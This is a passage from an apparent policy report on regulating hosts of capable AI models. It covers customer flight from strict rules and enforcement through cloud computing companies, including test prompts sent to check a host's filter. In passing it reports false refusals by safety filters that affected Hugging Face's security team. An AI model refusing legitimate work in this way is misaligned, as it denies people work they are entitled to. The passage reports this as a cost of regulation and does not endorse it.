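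Strict rules may also send customers to providers the rules don't cover. A 1% price increase would drive away very few of them, but false refusals could drive away more, as happened with Hugging Face's security team. Misusers will leave too. When protection depends on the provider with the weakest safeguards, a rule that covers half the providers may therefore prevent much less than half of the misuse, while those providers' honest customers still face the full price increase and all the false refusals.

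Regulators could instead work through the companies that rent out computing power. Ansari describes proposals by Egan and Heim, and by Heim and colleagues, under which these companies would verify their customers' identities, keep records and help enforce the rules. The proposals mainly concern customers who train large models, but many hosts rent their graphics processors from the same companies. A cloud company could refuse to serve a host that runs a capable model without a filter, even if the host is registered abroad.

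Rules enforced by computing companies would not reach a host that owns its hardware, or a fraud ring that runs the model on its own machines. They would also be harder to apply to the users of a model than to companies that train one, because a host handles many small automated requests instead of a few long jobs. A computing company could protect users' privacy by sending test prompts to check a host's filter instead of reading users' requests. It could suspend the host's account if the filter failed.
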